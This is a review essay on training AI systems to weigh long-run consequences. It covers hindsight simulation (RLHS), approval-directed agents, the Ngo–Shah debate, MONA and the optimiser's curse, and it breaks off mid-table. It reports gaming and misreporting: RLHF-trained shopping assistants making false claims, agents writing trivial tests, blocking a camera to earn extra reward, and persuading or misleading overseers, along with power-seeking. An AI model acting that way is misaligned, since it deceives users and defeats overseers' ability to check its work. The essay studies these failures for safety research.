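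Some facts about the long run cannot be learned from partial return preferences. If each clip is a single step, the discount factor doesn't affect which clip has more reward, so no number of answers is enough to work out how much people care about later years. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known work on training language models from preferences uses single-step clips. They prove that, given unlimited data, the best policies can be identified from regret preferences even when the discount factor is unknown.

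That proof requires people to judge regret correctly, which requires knowing what each end state is worth. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) separates people's goals from their beliefs about what end states are worth. One model it studies is the *bootstrapped return*, the reward in the clip plus the person's estimate of the value of what comes after it. A resident who wrongly thinks that hard pumping leaves the aquifer at 70 will score that clip at 78 and the refilling clip at 60. She prefers the wrong clip, although she may have the same goals as the town's hydrologist.

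Researchers have tried changing both the preference model and the people who give the preferences. *SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model that lies between partial return and regret, on the grounds that a viewer can often extrapolate beyond the end of a clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and redesigning the screens that show them the clips, so that their answers follow whichever preference model the designer has chosen. With either approach, someone still has to simulate long-run outcomes, such as the state of an aquifer in forty years, to show viewers what they would be.

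### Asking about imagined futures

An early method of this kind is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. It then searches for an imagined future τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a person's answer would be, p is the probability that the world model gives to that future, and λ sets the balance between useful and realistic questions. A person labels each step of the imagined future as good, unsafe or neutral, and the evaluator learns from the labels. An agent plans with the evaluator only after this process has finished.

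ReQueST looks for four kinds of future: those that several copies of the evaluator score differently, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like any that a person has labelled so far. Searching for high predicted rewards exposes mistakes that a planner would otherwise find later. For example, if the town's evaluator predicted the maximum reward for an aquifer full of brine, this search could produce such a future, and a resident could mark it as bad before anyone drilled.

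In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap that was far from where it had trained. ReQueST's evaluator recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose evaluators learned only from real behaviour failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that real behaviour would rarely reach the trap during training, so this difference in failure rates can't be used to predict the difference on other tasks.

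In all the ReQueST experiments, the users were programs that already knew the true reward, so the results don't show whether people can judge imagined futures, which may look strange. The navigation task worked with λ, the weight on realism, set to zero because the search could place the agent anywhere on the map. In a car-racing game, the best results came from futures that were feasible under the world model. ReQueST users label single steps, which suits harms that are visible at a particular moment, but an aquifer that declines by a few centimetres a year might look acceptable at each of forty labelled steps.

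### Foresight and hindsight

The person's judgement can also go wrong because the AI has influenced it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. People usually rate a conversation when it ends, before they have acted on the advice, so they have to guess how well the advice will work. The model can raise its rating by making that guess more optimistic.

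Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences first and asking for the rating afterwards. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and compare two quantities:

foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the state of the world after the conversation and z is the person's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the discounted utility she can expect over the following period if the world is in state s and she acts on z. In the foresight value, s comes from her own beliefs b, which the conversation has shaped. In the hindsight value, it comes from the AI's world model, whose internal state w need not depend on anything the AI told her.

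Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Honest advice leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. If the shop's chatbot falsely claims that one of the sets has 8K, she expects a purchase worth 1, so the foresight value of the false claim is 1. In the simulation, the claim leads her to buy the television, but the set still lacks 8K, so the hindsight value is −1. Training therefore rewards the false claim over honest advice unless the ratings are given in hindsight.

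Liang and colleagues add that this works even if the world model makes mistakes, because the AI's claims have no effect on those mistakes. This is true, but the AI can still gain from mistakes that are already there. If the world model wrongly simulates the television as having 8K with probability e, then the false claim has a hindsight value of

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

and it beats honest advice whenever e is above one half. Training could then teach the chatbot to recommend the very products that the world model overrates.

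### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method by training two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. Each customer chose among three products in one of ten categories and had a requirement that a product might not meet. Only the assistant could see every product's features. The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and said which shop had served it better. In the hindsight version, it learned how its purchases had turned out before comparing the shops. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

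The true result gets a separate score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are two standard ways of training on preferences. PPO first fits an evaluator to the preferences, while DPO uses them to adjust the assistant directly. "Partial hindsight" means that the customer learns only about the product it bought.

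| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost completely satisfied, but they would have done much better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings made the average result positive, but at 0.18 it was still far from the 1 that a customer gets for finding the cheapest suitable product. Most of the gain remained with the smaller world model, even though it simulated outcomes less accurately. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with assistants trained to recommend restaurants and online courses. Hindsight training on shopping alone also raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on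 a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary RLHF lowered it to 0.43.

They then asked 200 people to shop with pre-generated answers from assistants based on Llama-3-8B. People rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the rate of regretted decisions.

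| Assistant | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regretted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings are nearly identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either assistant. The study is good evidence that training an assistant on a simulated customer can help real customers, at least with purchases they can check right away.

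### Where the argument can fail

The simulation has to be independent of what the AI tells people. A chatbot's designer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A planner's world model needs the plan as input in order to simulate it, so the designer can leave out only the AI's arguments for the plan. The town's simulator should be given the depth of the wells and how fast they pump, but not the AI's claim that the rock is robust.

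This separation is harder to maintain when the AI's words are its action. If the AI publicly announces that the aquifer is safe, people will use more water, so the simulator has to predict the effect of the announcement without treating it as evidence that the aquifer is safe. The separation also breaks down over time if the AI writes reports that later become training data for the world model. Even in the shopping experiment, the judge saw the earlier conversation as well as the outcome, so flattering answers could still have affected the rating.

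Even an independent simulation can leave out what matters. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant, trained with partial hindsight, mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Seeing the outcome would not expose the omission, because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks. Similarly, a town that sees only a simulation of its wells never learns that a pipeline would have been better.

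The simulated judge also has to resemble real people. Liang and colleagues showed 30 people each of ten shopping scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated judge in all ten. The judge's purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A judge that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in eighteen tries. Majority votes also don't show how much people disagreed with each other. And every customer had an explicit requirement, whereas the residents of the town disagree about what their water supply is for.

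Finally, the harm has to appear within the simulated period. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge compares two policies after N simulated steps, the later consequences can change the difference in utility by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. The bound shrinks exponentially with N, but slowly when the long run counts for much. At γ = 0.95 it is 57 per cent of the largest possible difference after ten simulated years and 12 per cent after forty. At γ = 0.99 it is still 66 per cent after forty.

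A simulation that ends before the damage starts may be worse than none, because residents who have watched ten good simulated years will probably trust the wells more than if they had watched nothing.

### Simulating the effects of advice on society

Advice can harm people who were not part of the conversation. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model simulate what might happen to a society if someone acted on a chatbot's answer. The model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, and labels each with a likelihood, a severity and a time scale of days, months or years. The system keeps the most important events, identifies the groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and generates a response from each group's point of view. The chatbot then rewrites its answer using these responses.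 Sun and colleagues also trained models on the rewritten answers so that the simulation would not have to run every time.

GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 100 prompts sampled from each of three existing safety tests. A 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model without safety training wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini ran the simulation. Against a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer, simulation won 92, 76 and 54 per cent of the comparisons on the three tests and lost 2, 14 and 25 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers, simulation won 99, 61 and 50 per cent and lost 0, 18 and 39 per cent. Its advantage was smallest both times on the third test, which hides harmful requests inside long stories.

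Many of those prompts are openly harmful, so a chatbot can do well by refusing them without forecasting their effects on society. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote another 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm indirectly. They report an improvement of more than 20 per cent in recognising such harm. Part of this improvement may come from the labelling, because annotators worked from chains of consequences that a language model had already proposed.

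They also described Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests without naming the company or the year. The simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the new answer advised against the scheme. However, GPT-4o-mini was very probably trained on accounts of the scandal, and leaving out the company and year would not remove that knowledge.

None of these tests measures whether the simulated events would happen. Sun and colleagues classified the errors they found in the simulations, and 71.6 per cent were errors of causation, in which an event did not plausibly follow from the one before. Their method also does not assign calibrated probabilities to the steps, so a planner could use it to find that the town's wells might run dry, but not to weigh that risk against 40 units from a pipeline. The method is more useful for finding consequences to investigate than for scoring plans.

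### Harms that people may not notice

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that short-term ratings miss four kinds of long-term harm: to thinking and skills, to relationships, to emotional well-being, and to people's sense of identity and agency. These harms build up over months or years of use, and the people affected may not notice them, whereas a customer can see that a television lacks a feature. For example, an assistant that does someone's work gets high ratings for saving effort, even if the user gradually loses the ability to check the result. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then slowly eroded expertise.

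This review of other people's research does not claim that training methods are the only cause of these harms. It does identify a serious obstacle for hindsight simulation. The world model would have to predict how years of use change a person, and there is little suitable data to train it on. Diaries and long-running surveys are hard to scale up. Changes in a user's life are also difficult to attribute to one feature of a model, and the findings usually arrive after developers have finished training that model.

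Companies might choose an easier measure instead of having people judge outcomes. Denton and colleagues describe how recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value. In practice, this often meant measuring how long people kept using the product, which favors addictive products.

Even if a simulation were perfect, someone would still have to choose who judges the outcomes. A specialist who has lost her skills might be content with her assistant in year ten, although the prospect would have horrified her in year one. In the wetland example, too, today's preferences favoured the pipeline while later preferences favoured the wells. Denton and colleagues warn that overriding what people want now for the sake of their future welfare is paternalistic, and that cultures disagree about what welfare is.

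### Letting future people decide

One response to this problem is to ask neither today's residents nor whoever happens to be there in year forty, but people who have had time to become better judges. The Alignment Research Center develops this idea, known as *indirect normativity*, in its report on eliciting latent knowledge. Designers do not tell the evaluator what is good. They specify a process by which people could work it out, and the evaluator scores a plan by predicting the result:

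score(plan) = E[ the verdict that informed people would reach on the plan's consequences after long reflection ]

People today can come to trust these judges through a series of small steps. They consider several possible near futures and choose the people in one of them to continue the deliberation. Those people choose their own successors in the same way, and so on. At each step, the AI only has to answer fairly concrete questions, such as whether the people in a possible future are safe, healthy and free from manipulation. It does not have to explain to someone alive today why a distant and unfamiliar society is good or bad.

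The AI can compare plans even when it is unsure what people would conclude. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the town's descendants calling the draining of the wetland a terrible loss, worth −500, and 0.4 to their finding it acceptable, worth 60. The wells then score 0.6 × (−500) + 0.4 × 60 = −276. If the pipeline would score 40 under either verdict, the AI should build it and leave the question to the descendants. This kind of evaluator will often favour plans that keep people safe and their options open.

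The scheme requires the world model to represent human reflection well enough to predict where it leads, at least probabilistically. The reporter that answers the concrete questions must be truthful, and ensuring this is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge. People must also be able to recognise a trustworthy successor. If each yearly handover had a 0.99 probability of preserving the integrity of the process, a century of handovers would have a probability of only about 0.37. Honest successors could correct ordinary mistakes, but manipulation would be harder to correct because a manipulated group would choose the successors responsible for correcting it.

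If the judges live in the future they are judging, the plan can also change their preferences, as cheap water changed the residents' preferences. Judges from a separate, protected future avoid this problem, but they know about the wetland and its loss only from the AI's answers. They would also be judging lives quite unlike their own, and the people who live with the wells might reasonably object that nobody consulted them.

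A deeper objection is that reflection may not lead everyone to the same verdict. The town's farmers might end up approving the wells while the people who fish in the wetland end up condemning them, even if both groups have the same facts and unlimited time. The score would then depend on who took part and which arguments they heard first. Designers could average the verdicts or require agreement, but they would have to choose before any reflection took place, using their current values.

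## Having an overseer forecast the long run instead of the agent

An agent that plans far ahead can gain from early steps whose only effect is to inflate a later score. One remedy is to have the agent pick the next action with the best score and ignore all later scores. An *overseer*, a person or a group of people helped by AI, forecasts how useful each action will be in the long run, before anyone has seen its results. This forecast, called the overseer's *approval*, forms part of the action's score.

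In the town, a hydrologist could be the overseer. If she expects the town to stop pumping at the first decline, she rates drilling 64 and the pipeline 40, and the agent drills. A year later she rates the next set of actions. The agent chooses as if its discount factor were 0, but its choices can still form a forty-year plan because the hydrologist forecasts that far ahead.

### Approval-directed agents

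Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest, rather than the one it predicts will lead to results she would like. If the overseer is a hydrologist, an agent that seeks results might flood an old mine because it has worked out that the water will seep into the aquifer. An approval-directed agent would flood the mine only if the hydrologist herself expected that to do some good.

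Christiano later gave a practical reason for including the overseer's forecast in the reward. An action can matter mainly through its effects decades later, as when basic research leads to a better cancer treatment. In principle an agent could learn from the eventual result, but nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years for each reward. Christiano saw no real alternative to including the overseer's expectations in the reward. She has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be, though she can first let the agent act and observe the short-term effects. He accepted that an agent trained this way is limited by the overseer's ability to judge its actions.

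Forecasts over forty years are noisy, so he suggested asking for comparisons instead of scores. Suppose the hydrologist scores two pumping rates, each score has a typical error of 50, and the true difference is 5. If the errors are independent, the difference between her scores has a typical error of about 71, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. If she compares the two rates directly, much of her uncertainty about the rock and the rainfall affects both equally and cancels out.

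### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that training agents on approval makes them much harder to train and brings no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, who later helped develop the method described below, defended the approach. Both agreed that an agent trained only on its next score need not think short-sightedly. To predict what a far-sighted hydrologist will approve, it may have to work out the distant consequences for itself.

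Ngo's main complaint was that the overseer has to do the predicting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only need to recognise a good outcome, and the agent finds out which actions led to it. An overseer who rates actions in advance has to understand why each one will help, so she may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. The program AlphaGo learned Go from a rule for determining who has won. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had first had to understand the merits of each move.

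Shah replied that someone has to predict the distant effects, since nobody can wait a century to give feedback on one action, and we can't yet trust an agent to select actions by what we consider good. Ngo conceded that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must involve prediction either way, so the two nearly agree about the aquifer. They differ over actions whose results arrive within days or months. In Ngo's example, a trainer can give the agent no reward when it sends an email, then reward it when a good reply comes back. Shah hoped to make the overseer stronger than the agent, for instance by letting AI systems help her or argue both sides of a question for her. The overseer would then be slow and expensive, and the agent would be a fast approximation of her judgement.

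They also disagreed about how much harm mistakes do. Shah's central claim was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, but a small error in approval probably can't. Simple rewards tend to favour acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Approval favours them only if the overseer thinks they are a good idea. He pointed to a program that was trained on a boat-racing game and drove in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. A person watching would not have approved.

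Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever she expects to lead to more berries, she will approve of gaining power whenever power leads to berries, and the agent will learn to seek it. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo pointed out that a trainer who noticed the same thing could give the agent a low reward. Another participant thought many separate approvals would have to combine to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo didn't think they were separate, because the overseer would base them all on the same forecast of berries.

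Is approval, then, just a value function that someone computes in her head? Ngo showed that any approval function M(s, a) gives the best long-run values for some ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_a′ M(s′, a′)

The hydrologist rates drilling at 64, and this example uses no discounting. If the water level later declines, her best remaining rating is −20, for stopping. If it never declines, her best remaining rating is 100. The equivalent reward for drilling is therefore 64 + 20 = 84 when a decline follows and 64 − 100 = −36 when none does. Adding the best remaining rating to the reward gives a total of 64 in both cases, so an agent that maximises the total makes the same choices as one that follows her approval, even though the individual rewards look absurd.

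Shah accepted the algebra but asked what anyone would gain from the conversion. The hydrologist has already worked out how much each action contributes to the long run, and the agent would have to work it out again under the converted reward. Ngo said the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own training. Every policy, even acting at random, is the best one for some reward, so the existence of an equivalent reward doesn't show that an agent trained on approval would be dangerous.

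By the end, Shah and Ngo both traced their disagreement to whether people can judge actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought they mostly can. Most people reject killing one patient to save five with his organs, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by comparing predicted outcomes. A hydrologist might likewise refuse, out of professional habit, to keep pumping while the water level falls. Ngo expected habits to be little help in judging a strategy nobody has tried. Shah agreed that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences, but he expected overseers to remain more intelligent than their agents. Ngo had also mainly been considering overseers who are more intelligent than the agent. In a town with one hydrologist and a powerful planner, the planner may be more intelligent, and the hydrologist would then probably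 have to judge its proposals by their consequences.

Their last disagreement was over Shah's suggestion that the overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one. Ngo objected that this restores the original problem, because if a series of actions misleads her into thinking that the final state is wonderful, she will approve of every action in the series. Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over N actions, the overseer should judge before N actions have passed.

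Ngo went further and argued that a good enough forecast can have the same effect. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished novel would contain effective propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, so she reads the propaganda in her own prediction. A vaguer prediction might not persuade her, but an overseer limited to vague predictions couldn't supervise the building of a rocket, which depends on details such as the right bolts. This argument assumes that persuasion needs no more detail than useful work does, and neither of them had evidence about this.

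### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It targets *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers don't want, and it is multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

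In state sᵢ, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning takes the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ]

A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. She may use a written rule, a model trained on human preferences or even a research project to arrive at rᴬ. She should not use the observed consequences of the agent's action.

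Suppose bypassing a valve costs the town 5 this year and makes a meter over-report the water delivered by 3 in each of the next forty years. With no discounting, an ordinary agent expects −5 + 120 = 115 from the bypass, so it bypasses the valve. A MONA agent gets −5 plus the hydrologist's approval. If she sees no use for the bypass and gives it 0, the agent leaves the valve alone, even though she never suspected a problem with the meter. The design fails if she wrongly believes the bypass improves the flow and gives it 10.

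Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the action through the variable to something that counts in the agent's objective. For an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ, such paths run through the state the action produces, every later state, and every reward from that step on. For a MONA agent, they run only through the state the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Later states and rewards still depend on the action, but they don't count in the MONA agent's objective.

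A MONA agent is still trained to gain the overseer's approval, so it can benefit from making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour. Training might produce a hack by accident if the hack's first step happens to score well for other reasons, and an agent that acquired unwanted goals elsewhere could pursue a hack that its training does not reward.

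If approval equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy, a MONA agent's policy is also the best possible. If approval comes from the value function of some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, but it can still inherit the expert's errors. For example, if the expert is a manager who rarely stops pumping in time, the agent will stop in time, but before drilling it will undervalue the wells, as a planner with an outdated value function does.

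### Tests that are too easy to fail

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

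Both training methods used identical rewards, and the score for the tests served as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the reward for the program reinforce the way the agent had written its tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was typically repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinarily trained agent's programs returned a constant.

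Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate tests that the agent never saw. A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the agent that wrote worse code. The approval in this experiment was also weak, because it removed the MONA agent's reason to write empty tests without giving it a reason to write thorough ones. The method therefore relied on the model writing reasonable tests to begin with. Both agents could also still write a program that simply lists the expected answers to its tests. MONA doesn't prevent this hack because it takes only a single step.

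In a two-step loan-review task, ordinary training produced decisions that depended on an applicant's nationality even with a monitor in place, while MONA's decisions did not.

### A camera, two boxes and a longer horizon

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both. This earns the agent 2, before step penalties. The designers' own scoring gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, for a total of 0.

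Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy by the designers' standard and used its value function as approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. At intermediate horizons, the agent adds up the rewards of the next few steps and relies on the overseer for everything after that. This is the n-step calculation that MuZero uses, with the overseer in place of the learned value function.

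Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent fail at the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, and even with heavy noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance with no hacking. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

The researchers also tested whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never come across it. They started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box, which is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, not just what the agent happens to try. However, the approval came from the correct solution, so the experiment shows what an overseer can achieve if her forecasts are right or randomly wrong. A hydrologist's errors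 would probably be systematic. If she overrates wells in general, collecting more of her approvals will not average out the error.

### When approval depends on results

The experiments are also relevant to Ngo and Shah's disagreement about waiting. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial. A fixed copy of the model completed the task from where the agent left off, and its result served as the approval for the agent's step. The agent still optimised only one step, but the hacking returned because the agent learned to make its step useful to the fixed copy. Ngo was right that approval based on results can restore the problem, and the experiment supports the rule that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer.

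Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She rejects plans whose benefit she can't see |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
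| She finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The hindsight ratings described earlier, in which people judge simulated outcomes, belong towards the bottom of this table. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer for systems far more capable than people.

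The choice between the first two rows matters to the town, because a hydrologist who judges drilling by what she would do herself will overrate the wells if the council controls the pumps and is slower to stop pumping than she would be. If a prediction market pays out according to the auditors' records, traders who know about the valve bypass will bet that it leads to excellent figures, and the hydrologist may approve the bypass because of their bets.

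### A learned overseer

A model would have to supply most of the approval, since no hydrologist can rate millions of actions. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the camera environment. He trained one model to predict the probability that a step belongs to the intended behaviour and another the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

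| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from reference data that the original team released, so they confirm its published result but are not a new test of it. Only the last row comes from Heath's own runs, in which he trained agents for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run used 1,536 steps, or about thirty full-length episodes, and its approval models learned from 512 examples.

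Heath plausibly attributes the low success rate to too little training. But that could also explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that usually fails to push one box into the hole will rarely manage to block a camera and push in two. Only longer runs could show whether hacking stays at zero once the agent becomes competent. The approval models also had to learn what a hack looks like, which loses part of MONA's appeal, because the original method does not need an overseer who can recognise one.

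### Good strategies that nobody foresees

In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would have given it low approval. The method rules out strategies that people don't understand, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent.

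How much this costs depends on how often a strategy that looks excellent to the agent, but makes no sense to anyone else, really is excellent. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 90 for such a plan. With probability q it is right. Otherwise the plan exploits an error in the evaluator and is really worth −200. The best plan that the hydrologist understands is worth 64. The mysterious plan is the better choice only if

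90q − 200(1 − q) > 64

which requires q to be above 0.91. In Go the rules settle who has won, so q is close to 1 and giving up such moves is expensive. Nobody knows what q is for an aquifer, and a powerful search for high scores tends to lower it.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised more monitoring first, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They would use MONA where measures of success are poor and nobody can reliably judge the agent's steps, or where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

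An overseer can recover some of the lost strategies by letting the agent explain an action before she rates it. The hydrologist might then see why flooding the mine would help. But the agent can also use its explanation to win approval by persuasion within a single step, which MONA doesn't prevent.

The overseer could also approve of measures that have worked before, even if nobody knows why. Christiano thought that refusing to do this would severely limit the agent, because many useful actions work for reasons that are hard to discover. But he also saw that if past successes include cases in which a faulty meter made things look good, she will approve of whatever made the meter faulty. Her approval then depends on results again, through her memory of past trials instead of the current one. Christiano proposed ensuring that the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, which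 he regarded as an unsolved problem.

How well this works also depends on the size of each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and none can do unacceptable harm. A year of pumping can meet that condition if the town can stop in time. Drilling into a fragile aquifer may not meet it, and signing a fifty-year contract to supply water does not. For decisions like these, MONA can remove the agent's reason to set up a later deception, but the town still depends on the hydrologist's forty-year forecast.

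## What happens when a planner searches for high scores

Any evaluator, including a hydrologist making forecasts, will score some plans too high and others too low. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will therefore tend to pick one whose score is too high. This happens even if the errors average to zero and nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the town's planner compares pumping schedules that are all worth exactly 40. Each score has its own normally distributed error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (typical size) of 20. The scores are right on average, but the planner reports only the highest. Measured in standard deviations, the largest of n such errors has an expected size of

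n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x. This is a case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), which covers every rank from largest to smallest. It gives about 1.5 for ten schedules, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. With a hundred schedules, the town can expect to read a score of about 90 for a plan worth 40.

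James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It weakens when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest score is then often the best one. Their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen option is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is overrated by 0.54 (the original paper said 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

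If every score is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest score is still the best guess, even if it is overrated. The curse leads to bad decisions when the town compares the winner with an option whose value it knows well, or when some scores are noisier than others.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, an expectation about how good such plans usually are. When the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted score is

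prior mean + w × (score − prior mean), with w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Suppose plans are usually worth 40, with a spread of 20. A familiar plan scores 60 with a typical error of 10, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 56. An unfamiliar plan scores 90 with a typical error of 40, so w is 0.2 and the adjusted score is 50, which now ranks it below the familiar plan.

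The town can estimate the prior from the scores of many plans, using the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes in a look back at Smith and Winkler's work. But a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted scores are only new estimates, which may have the same problem. The objection is sound if the assumptions behind the adjustment are wrong. If the planner assumes the unfamiliar plan's typical error is 10 when it is 40, it will adjust the score to 80, and a wide search will favour plans whose errors the planner has underestimated.

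### Rare, large errors

When the errors are normally distributed, searching more plans still helps. If the true values and the errors both have a spread of 20, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best of ten plans scores about 84 and is worth about 62, while the best of a thousand scores about 132 and is worth about 86. The second plan falls further short of its score, but the town is still better off with it.

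Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally huge, change this. Suppose the evaluator scores 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly, and their true values are spread around 40 as before. The remaining plan exploits a fault, so it scores 300 although it would ruin the aquifer and is worth −200. If the planner draws plans at random and keeps the best, the expected results are:

| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | True value |
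|---|---|---|
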